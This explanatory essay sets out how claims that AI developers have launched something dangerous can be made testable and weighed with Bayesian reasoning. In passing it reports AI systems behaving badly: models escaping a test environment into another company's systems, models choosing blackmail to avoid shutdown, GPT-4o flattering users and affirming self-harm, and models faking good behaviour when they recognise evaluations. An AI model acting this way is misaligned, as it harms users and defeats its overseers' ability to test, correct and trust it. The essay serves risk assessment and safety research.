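# Have AI developers already launched something dangerous? How such claims can be assessed

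## What the claim says and how to make it testable

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing software or operating a computer for someone. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week. Some people, both inside and outside the companies that build these systems, think that at least one system already in use has dangerous properties that nobody has found, or that somebody has found and kept quiet about. People usually make this claim too vaguely for anyone to check it, without specifying which system they mean, what makes it dangerous or what it should be compared with.

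The idea isn't far-fetched, though, and the reason lies in how developers make these systems.

### From training to launch

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI development in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Finally, they build the model into a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat window and adds web access and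 content processing.

Programmers can read back the instructions in ordinary software, but no one writes the rules by which this kind of model works. The model develops its own internal patterns during training, and some of its abilities surprise even people who know everything about the training set-up. Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and at some point they stop testing and launch it.

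A launch means that somebody puts the system to real use. The company may use the system only internally, give access to selected customers, run a public service (either a chatbot or a connection that other companies' software can call), or publish the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The form of launch determines who could encounter a dangerous property and what the developer can still do about it. A company can patch or switch off a service that it hosts, but it can't do this to copies on other people's machines.

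### Why internal use counts

Internal use is the easiest form to overlook, although it usually comes first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before public release.

Whether this counts as "deployment" depends partly on the definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, found that most definitions of "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release, and that some explicitly covered internal use. California's SB 53, an AI safety law already in force, distinguishes deployment from internal use. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the law requires developers to review their safeguards when they decide to "deploy" a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Anyone who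 says that a company has deployed something dangerous should therefore specify whether they mean external release or internal use.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, makes the substantive case for counting internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It contrasts AI models with products such as cars, which manufacturers crash-test before sale because the main danger is to customers. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it's still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it for their own ends, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. A test just before public release comes too late to address these risks. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before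 widespread internal use, though it still considers testing before release likely to be necessary.

A model's weights are worth stealing from the day training ends, whether or not anyone uses the model, and METR notes that stopping work on a model doesn't remove this danger. Internal use is a kind of launch because it adds other risks, namely that staff misuse the model or that it misbehaves while it works.

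In early 2025, most of the argument was about what could happen. By July 2026, Transformer could cite a case in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing. Outsiders still have few ways to check such claims. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but they file those reports privately with a state office.

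### Hazard, harm and risk

"Dangerous" covers several ideas that safety engineers distinguish. Harm is the damage itself, such as injury or loss of life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, as does the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction for people who record such events, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards".

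The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it meets a particular set of worst-case conditions around the system, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies this definition to AI. A model's ability to write working attack software, for example, hurts someone only if an attacker reaches the model, gets past its filters and finds a victim with weak defences. A hazardous property is therefore a feature of a system that could contribute to serious harm under some conditions of use. Such a property can exist for years without hurting anyone, so a year without harm doesn't show that it's absent.

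The short formula for risk also needs care, because a probability is always the probability of a particular event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year. In an invented case, a harmful answer turns up once in a million conversations, and people hold a hundred million conversations a year. Any one conversation is almost certain to be safe, but about a hundred harmful answers can be expected over the year, and the chance of getting none is practically zero. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the system is dangerous.

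### Five blanks to fill in

"They have launched something dangerous" becomes testable once the speaker specifies the system and its version, the property said to be dangerous, the conditions of use, the level that counts as dangerous, and what the system is being compared with.

The version matters because one product name can cover several systems. Companies update their models, and they often keep a variant without guardrails for internal tests. A finding about that variant may not apply to the public service. The property has to be something an observer could recognise, such as "gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent". "Is misaligned" is too vague without a description of the behaviour. The conditions include who is using the system, which tools it has, whether its filters are on and how many attempts the user gets. If the weights are published, the conditions also include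 any further training that outsiders might add. The invented example above shows why the level needs a unit, such as per message, per user or per year.

People most often leave out the comparison. If a search engine already gives a would-be poisoner the same help, a chatbot that gives it too has changed little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the risk a model adds to what already exists its marginal risk. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) sets out their framework in six steps. Assessors first identify the threat, then consider how large the risk and how good the defences would be without the model. After that, they consider what the model adds, how easily people could defend against the addition, and what their answer assumes. One way to measure what the model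 adds is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI model and others attempt it with, for example, only the internet.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of openly available models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline of what people could already do without them. Without that baseline, evaluators may mistake something anyone could already do for a new danger, or base their reassurance on a guess about what was possible before.

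To judge whether a dangerous model has already been released, the baseline should be the world before such models, so a search engine is a better comparison than the previous chatbot. Marginal risk often means risk beyond what *existing models* already pose. That definition is sensible for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but under it, a dangerous model from last year would make an equally dangerous one this year look harmless.

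### Three claims that run together

Even with the vocabulary in order, people who say that AI companies have launched something dangerous may be making any of three claims:

1. The specific claim: a named system has a named hazardous property.
2. The existential claim: some system in use has some hazardous property.
3. The no-proof claim: nobody has shown that the systems in use are safe.

The specific claim is the ordinary scientific kind. Once the five blanks are full, evidence can count for it or against it.

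One confirmed case would prove the existential claim, but no amount of fruitless searching would refute it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper built much of his work on this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere, whereas one black swan refutes "all swans are white". The asymmetry is awkward for companies too. "None of our systems has a hazardous property" is a universal claim, like the one about swans, and the most that testing can do to support it is fail to find a counterexample.

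Companies have launched a limited number of systems, but an investigator would have to check each one under every condition of use. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically can't anticipate every way people might use a system in an open-ended setting. When a system's weights are published, the list of versions to check can also keep growing, because anyone can make a new one.

None of this makes the existential claim false or worthless, and a long, competent search that finds nothing should still lower one's confidence in it. But if the suspected model turns out to be fine, a defender of the claim can always say that the hazard lies in another model, or in the same one with different tools. Popper proposed attaching the bare claim to something more definite, and gave the example of hafnium, element 72. Chemists who knew only that the element ought to exist searched for it in vain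 until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The existential claim can also be trivially true. If "hazardous" has no threshold and no comparison, some launched AI system is certainly hazardous in the same sense that every kitchen is.

The no-proof claim is about what people know, so it could be true even of a perfectly safe system. It has good support. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write that most tests before release provide limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests didn't establish that the models would help, either. To be testable, the no-proof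 claim must also specify a standard of proof. Nobody has shown any complex technology to be safe beyond all doubt, so the useful question is what evidence would be enough for each use.

### A specimen

A post on a public online forum in August 2026 mixes all three. The author asked readers to criticise the post's central claim, that we don't know how capable or dangerous autonomous AI systems already are. The post gives a source for most of its facts, so it is a fairer example than an unsourced post would be.

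| What the post asserts | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems | Specific, about internal models under test | Logs from both companies |
| Leading models chose blackmail in a controlled study to avoid a shutdown | Specific, for simulated conditions only | Repeating the study |
| No existing system can certify that a model behaves safely in live use | No-proof | A working method, once the author says what certifying requires |
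| One pre-release check misses rare failures, so live use contains a steady stream of them | Begins as no-proof and ends as existential | One real example would confirm it; no search could refute it |

The post's central claim is also a no-proof claim, and a reasonable one. It becomes alarming because it appears next to specific cases, so that "we can't measure this" starts to sound like "this is happening". The post ends with a correct warning not to mistake the limits of measurement for the limits of what the systems can do, but the limits of measurement aren't evidence of hidden abilities either.

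The assertion in the table's last row shows the slide most clearly. It relies on OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model and counts the bad answers. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The post reports this figure correctly but adds that in real use "that is a steady stream of undetected failures". That doesn't follow, because the figure is roughly how common a behaviour could be without this method detecting it, and isn't evidence that any such behaviour exists. OpenAI also uses other tests for rarer failures, including attempts to provoke them on purpose, which may catch what this method misses. "Failures" can also mean many things, since the 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour that OpenAI tracked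 include lying about tools, which is bad but far from catastrophic.

The author does have a point about scale. If a behaviour occurs once in a million messages, well below what the method can measure, a billion messages will contain about a thousand instances. A testable version keeps that point and fills in the blanks. The following sentence is made up to show the form, and there is no particular reason to think it true:

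> In the public ChatGPT service, with its normal safeguards on, GPT-5.4 Thinking gives working instructions for breaking into someone else's computer at least once per ten million messages, and untrained people succeed more often with those instructions than with only a search engine.

This claim can be tested. If it is true, a random sample of a hundred million messages should contain about ten such answers. If reviewers who can recognise such answers find none, the first half of the claim is almost certainly false. If they find some, an uplift study can test the second half. The conversations are private, so outsiders would need OpenAI to draw the sample or give them access.

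## Unknown capabilities and unknown risks

The made-up claim about GPT-5.4 Thinking combined a statement about the system (it gives working instructions for breaking into computers) with a statement about the world (untrained people succeed more often with those instructions). A company can know whether one is true without knowing whether the other is. People who say that AI developers don't know what they have launched rarely specify which of the two is unknown. This matters because a test that settles one may not help settle the other.

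### What exactly is unknown

An *unknown capability* is something a system can do that the relevant people have not established. "Can do" refers to the best performance anyone can get out of the system. Someone has established a capability once they have made the system do the task under stated conditions and can do it again. Suspecting a capability is not enough. In 2025, for example, some developers couldn't rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons, but they had not established whether the models would.

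*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper on failure modes, defines the unassessed remainder as the set of behaviours and capabilities that matter in the contexts under assessment but that evaluators have not adequately characterised. The paper warns that this remainder is a concept and can't serve as an inventory. Nobody can count its members, so a developer can't meaningfully claim to have tested 90% of what matters.

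An *unknown risk* is a path to harm that the relevant people haven't recognised, or have recognised without working out how likely or how severe the harm is. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about what effects AI will have from uncertainty about how probable they are. An unknown risk may arise entirely from abilities that everyone knows about.

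Finding risks that nobody has listed is a different task from estimating the size of known ones, which is hard but routine. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that nobody can fully enumerate the relevant events. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' safety policies, therefore has a separate criterion for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers nobody specified in advance. The raters want developers to look for new kinds of danger and for changes within familiar ones. Their example is a model that can take in more text at once and so learns new tasks better from its instructions. One policy scored 0% on this criterion because it mentioned no such procedure.

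People can also be unaware of a system's propensities. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues wanted developers to test for both, because a model that could do great harm may or may not be inclined to. Testers look for a capability by trying as hard as they can to draw it out, and one repeatable success is enough to show that the model has it. To find a propensity, they have to steer the model as little as possible and count how often the behaviour occurs, since almost any capable model will lie if asked.

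### Unknown to whom

The "relevant people" in these definitions may be the developer, outside evaluators, attackers or the public, and they often know different things. If a developer knows about a dangerous ability and the public doesn't, the problem is secrecy, which more testing by the company won't solve. If an attacker knows about the ability and the developer doesn't, nobody is trying to guard against it.

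Users sometimes notice a risk before anyone else does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. The developer of an open-weight model may be the last to find out. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that the companies behind these models have no idea how people are using them.

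So "this capability was unknown" is an unfinished sentence until the speaker adds to whom, and when.

### Four combinations

In the table below, "known" means known to developers and researchers at the time of the case. Each cell also gives a method that could have revealed what was unknown or, if nothing was unknown, the method that measured the harm.

| | Risk known | Risk unknown |
|---|---|---|
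| Capability known | Sexualised deepfakes of children. Surveys measured the harm. | GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. A test for flattery could have revealed it. |
| Capability unknown | A chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in code. Red teaming with disguised requests could have revealed it. | GPT-3's better reasoning when it wrote out its steps. Trying many styles of prompt, and then asking what harm the extra ability allowed, could have revealed it. |

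Deepfakes show that knowing about a risk doesn't eliminate it. It is common knowledge that image generators can produce them, and Casper and colleagues cite a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who said that someone had turned their image into a sexually explicit deepfake in the past year.

The coded request comes from *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the previous edition of the same document. The system complied consistently, but people discovered this only after its release. People had long worried that a chatbot might give out weapons instructions, but nobody had established that this particular method worked. The launched system could give such instructions to anyone who found the right input, and that is what matters in assessing the launch, whether one calls it a capability or a failed safeguard.

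GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues call this kind of unnoticed ability a capability overhang. Anyone who assessed GPT-3's risks before then underestimated its reasoning, and so overlooked or underestimated any harm that depended on better reasoning. Shevlane and colleagues don't name any harm that resulted. Examples of an unknown capability with an unknown risk are always historical, because once someone can describe a case, it is no longer unknown.

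### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Much of the resulting behaviour was merely silly, but OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

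During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and trains it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

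OpenAI did check the update before launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which put the model through prepared questions on things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users for comparison, people seemed to like it.
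- Some of the in-house experts who chat with each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The experts didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

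A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test recorded, among other things, whether users gave answers a thumbs-up, and users often reward flattery with one. A more sycophantic model would therefore tend to look better however many people tested it. Thumbs-up ratings had also been one of the training signals, so the company was partly judging the model by a measure that had helped make it sycophantic.

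The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users shared screenshots of the results, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the company knew that something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

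None of this involved a new capability. The April version flattered users without being asked, but earlier versions could already do so on request. This was a change in propensity, so even a perfect test of the model's abilities would have missed it. The risk was known in general terms, but nobody had estimated its size for this version or for the way people had come to use ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people were turning to it for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Tests aimed at malicious users are not much use for finding risks to ordinary users in ordinary conversations.

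Casper and colleagues write that the model affirmed unhealthy behaviours in some users, including self-harm. They use the case to illustrate that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model will do. The extent of the harm from the update is much less clear, because OpenAI did not say in either of its posts how often the model misbehaved or how many people it affected badly. After the rollback, the company started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

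### How capability and risk come apart

Nobody has settled how much a capability test should count in a decision about risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the question as unsolved. An example with invented numbers helps show why.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious cyberattack. Model A raises an attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points, but its safeguards block 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get its help. It therefore helps one person and adds, on average, half a successful attack a year. Model B raises the chance of success by only 5 points, but it has no working safeguards, so it helps all 1,000 people and adds 50 successful attacks a year. Model B is a hundred times as dangerous even though it is less capable, so ranking the two models by capability would give the wrong order of risk.

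| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get the model's help | 0.1% | 100% |
| Added chance of success | 50 points | 5 points |
| Added attacks per year | 0.5 | 50 |

METR has similarly judged that a model had plausibly crossed a capability threshold but that the risk was still low. GPT-4o's flattery is the reverse case, because flattering people takes hardly any ability but could have harmed many of them. If it had seriously misled even one in ten thousand of 500 million weekly users, it would have misled 50,000 people.

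Capability is still worth measuring when the present risk is small, because it determines how much harm a model could do if everything else went wrong. If Model A's safeguards failed completely, it would add 500 attacks a year, ten times as many as Model B.

### Abilities that depend on later tools

Suppose a model can't do something dangerous at launch, and a year later somebody builds a tool that lets it do so. Did the company launch a model with an unknown capability?

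Models gain capabilities after their initial training often enough that the definitions need to account for it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews improvements of this kind, including web browsers and other tools, better prompts, and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps. It compares them by estimating how much extra computing power in training would have raised performance by the same amount. Most of the improvements surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any additional training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures come from benchmarks, and different improvements help with different tasks, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

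A sensible rule is that a model had a capability at launch if a competent tester could have demonstrated it that day with what was then available. Step-by-step prompting required only the idea, so GPT-3 had that capability from the start, although people didn't know. If the ability depends on a tool that didn't exist yet, the model and the tool together make a new system with a new capability. The developer then failed to predict a capability, which is a lesser fault than failing to notice one that was already there.

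The rule settles what the developer could have known, but it doesn't change the harm to the victim. A launch assessment that covers only the tools available on launch day goes out of date as tools improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that policy may need to anticipate such improvements. A developer that hosts its service can at least test it again when a new tool appears and restrict access if the results are bad.

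### When the model stays the same

A developer that releases open weights no longer has that option, because other people hold complete copies of the model. It can release a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that this works only if the people who build on the model choose to adopt it, and someone using the model for crime has no reason to. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. If it had published the weights, it could only have asked people to stop using them.

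A published model can become more or less dangerous without itself changing. The framework assesses danger along four dimensions: the setting in which people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the result. Only the third is mainly about the model. For example, a published model might be good at attacking one brand of hospital software. If no hospital uses the software, the model is harmless in this respect. If a thousand hospitals install it next year, the same model becomes a serious problem, and if the manufacturer then fixes the flaw, the model is harmless again. The model has the capability throughout, whether or not anyone knows about it.

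Add-ons mostly make a model more dangerous. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government agency report, explains that people with direct access to a model's weights can strip out its safety features and augment it into a more dangerous system. One person who does this can share the result with everyone else. The framework adds that safeguards may also wear away by accident when someone trains the model further on harmless data. The largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which gives some protection by limiting this kind of misuse to well-resourced groups. That protection will weaken if running and retraining them becomes easier.

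Open release lets more people examine the model directly, which improves the chance of finding unknown capabilities, but the developer can no longer see how people use it. That trade may well be a good one for a weak model. It is riskier for a strong model, because the release cannot be undone when someone discovers a dangerous capability. The framework therefore calls for developers to set stricter limits before publishing weights than they would for a hosted service, where safeguards can reduce some of the risk.

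*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices differ widely among developers and countries. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate, so a series of releases that each looked acceptable can substantially increase overall risk.

### A dangerous ability behind safeguards that hold

The last hard case is a hosted model that could help someone build a biological weapon, behind filters that block every attempt to get that help. The developer may know all about this hazardous capability, but the public service poses little risk as long as the filters work. Saying that the developer has launched something dangerous would then be misleading about the service, even though it is true of the model.

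Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. This is a reasonable rule for deciding how much protection a model needs. But it isn't an estimate of risk, because it assumes the misuse or harmful aims instead of estimating how likely they are.

This defence also assumes that the filters keep working, which is a large assumption. Casper and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems in use. They consider safeguards useful but write that leading models remain persistently vulnerable. A company that relies on filters therefore needs evidence about them as well as about its model, and has to keep collecting it as attackers learn new methods. The filters also protect only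 the copy that the company runs. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without filters and train away any remaining refusals. The company could then no longer withdraw the capability, just as if it had published the weights.

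## How far evidence should move the claim

Suppose someone has filled in all five blanks in a claim about a launched system, and then a test finds no problem or a user posts a worrying screenshot. Such evidence is usually neither conclusive nor worthless, though people tend to treat it as one or the other. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much it should change their confidence in the claim.

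### Bayes' rule

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 launched systems have some hazardous property. The probability that a given system has the property before anyone tests it, called the prior, is therefore 10%. A test detects the property in 60% of the systems that have it (its detection power) and gives a false alarm for 5% of the systems that don't.

The test therefore flags 60 of the 100 hazardous systems and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 105 flagged systems, 60 are hazardous, so a positive result raises the probability from 10% to about 57%. Of the 895 systems that pass, 40 are hazardous, so a clean result lowers it to about 4.5%.

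The arithmetic is quicker with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule then takes this form:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 weakens it. For a positive test the ratio is 60% ÷ 5%, or 12, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 12 to 9. For a clean test it is 40% ÷ 95%, or about 0.42. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) gives 3 and 10 as the conventional levels for "substantial" and "strong" evidence. The equivalents for evidence against a claim are a third and a tenth, so one clean test with 60% power falls short of "substantial" evidence against it.

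Both halves of the ratio matter. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on arguing that systems are safe, bases the weight of evidence on how well it separates a claim from its counterclaim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example in which testers put 520 prompts to a model and get one harmful answer. If the model's rate of harmful answers can only be 1% or 0.5%, the testers should have expected about five at the higher rate or about two and a half at the lower. Getting only one favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, so in this comparison the result counts in the model's favour even though it includes a harmful answer.

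The prior is the weak point, because nobody has a well-founded figure for how often launched AI systems have a given hazard. Someone who starts at 1% will be at about 11% after the positive test, and someone who starts at 50% will be at about 92%. But they can agree that the test multiplied the odds by 12, and so know that their disagreement is about the prior.

A claim with a low prior can also remain unlikely after a good test comes back positive. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* gives the example of tuberculosis. A chest X-ray comes back positive for about 73% of people who have the disease, yet fewer than three in a thousand people with a positive X-ray have it, because the disease is rare among those tested. Anyone who screens thousands of AI systems or millions of conversations for a rare hazard should likewise expect most alarms to be false.

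### Absence of evidence

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the title of a 1995 paper by the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland, and Pawel and colleagues call it a mantra of the statistical and medical literature. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view, writing in a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics site, that "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence".

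Yudkowsky is right about which way a clean result should move the probability. Before the test in the example, there was a 10.5% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to 57%, and an 89.5% chance of a clean one, which would lower it to 4.5%. The average of those two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%, so if one result would raise the probability, the other has to lower it. A critic who would have treated a positive test as support for the claim therefore can't dismiss a clean one as meaningless.

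The slogan is a useful warning about the size of the change, which depends on detection power:

| Detection power | Probability after a clean test | Probability after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

(The prior is 10% and the false-alarm rate 5% throughout.)

In the last row, the test flags hazardous and harmless systems equally often, so its results carry no information. The same is true if nobody ran a test. A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a hazard the more likely it is that the hazard would have been reported, and this settles most of the dispute.

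It also shows that public silence is weak evidence that a hazard is absent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an outsider has looked for a given hazard in the right way, a 50% chance that they would recognise it, and an 80% chance that they would then publish. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that a real hazard would have been reported, which is the power of "nobody has reported anything" as a test. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, silence lowers a 10% probability of the hazard to only about 9.3%.

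Even scientists can mistake a failure to find an effect for evidence that there is none. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated some published experiments that had found no effect. One of its criteria counted a repeat as successful if neither study found a statistically significant effect, and 11 of 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues point out that anyone can pass this test by running a study too small to detect an effect. They reanalysed the results using Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that allow for a range of possible effects. Both studies favoured "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 in only one of the 15 pairs. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no effect" but not for it, so researchers who want to show absence need other methods, such as likelihood ratios.

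All of this requires knowing the procedure's power, which evaluators can measure directly with a positive control. They run the procedure on a model that they know has the property and count how often they find it. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate, and that without it nobody can weigh a clean result. Evaluators also need to measure how often the procedure flags safe models. By Kaur's figures, one clean run of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones gives more evidence than five clean runs of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones.

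*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such controls, language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours for auditors to find. The auditors' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, so power measured on one sort of model may not apply to another, let alone to a hazard that arose by accident. For rare behaviour, power also depends on the number of trials. If the behaviour never appears in a given number of trials, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

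A clean test is weaker evidence against the existential claim that some system somewhere is hazardous. Suppose companies have launched 20 systems, each with a 10% prior probability of being hazardous, and each passes one test with 60% power. The probability for each system falls to 4.5%. If the 20 cases are independent, the probability that at least one is hazardous falls from 88% to 60%. A company can therefore reasonably be reassured about its own product while an outsider remains worried about the industry.

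### When many clean tests add little

If one clean test with 60% power multiplies the odds by 0.42, five such tests would multiply them by 0.42 five times, lowering the probability from 10% to about 0.15%, or roughly one in 700. This assumes the tests are independent, meaning that if one test misses a hazard, the next is no more likely to miss it.

Now suppose that 30% of such hazards would be invisible to all five tests, perhaps because the dangerous behaviour appears only in a language that none of the testers speaks. Each test still has an overall power of 60% if it catches about 86% of the visible hazards. Five clean tests then rule out nearly all the visible hazards but none of the invisible ones, which leaves the probability at about 4.1%. The first test had already lowered it to 4.5%, so the other four lowered it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

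The 4.1% figure assumes that a system with an invisible hazard never sets off a false alarm. If such a system sets off false alarms as often as a harmless one does, five clean tests give about 3.2%, and more tests of this sort will not lower the figure.

Under the more pessimistic assumption, the probability is lowest after two clean tests, at 3.7%, and then starts to rise. This happens because about one harmless system in four would have set off at least one false alarm in five tests, so a perfect record begins to look suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues work out the same effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They start from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. The probability of guilt then never reaches 95%, however many witnesses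 all pick him. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

An AI model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would produce this kind of record. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) reports some such behaviour in all eight large models in its main experiment. Kaur adds that evaluation awareness can also spoil the positive control. If the reference model behaves naturally while the target model recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour, the measured power will be too high.

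More ordinary causes are probably more common. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that several safety measures a developer presents separately may share the same budget, team and research insights. Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages and adjusts each one to the previous reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

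After the five clean tests, a sixth clean result from the same sort of test leaves the probability of a hazard above 4%. A clean result from a test that works differently, catching 60% of the hazards the others can't see with the usual false-alarm rate, lowers it to about 1.8%. So when a company reports that its model passed a long list of evaluations, the length of the list is less informative than whether one blind spot could explain all the passes.

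### Which evidence counts most

The table below ranks the common kinds of evidence by likelihood ratio, first for the claim and then against it. The ratios are invented and show only plausible relative sizes. A real case could easily change the order.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes | What the ratio depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration that others have reproduced | 100 | 92% | How easily a mistake could survive repetition |
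| Documented incident | 20 | 69% | Whether the logs rule out other causes |
| Unexplained anomaly | 3 | 25% | How often harmless systems do odd things |
| Expert's suspicion without details | 2 | 18% | How often the expert suspects harmless systems |
| Clean search with 95% power | 0.05 | 0.6% | Whether someone measured the power |
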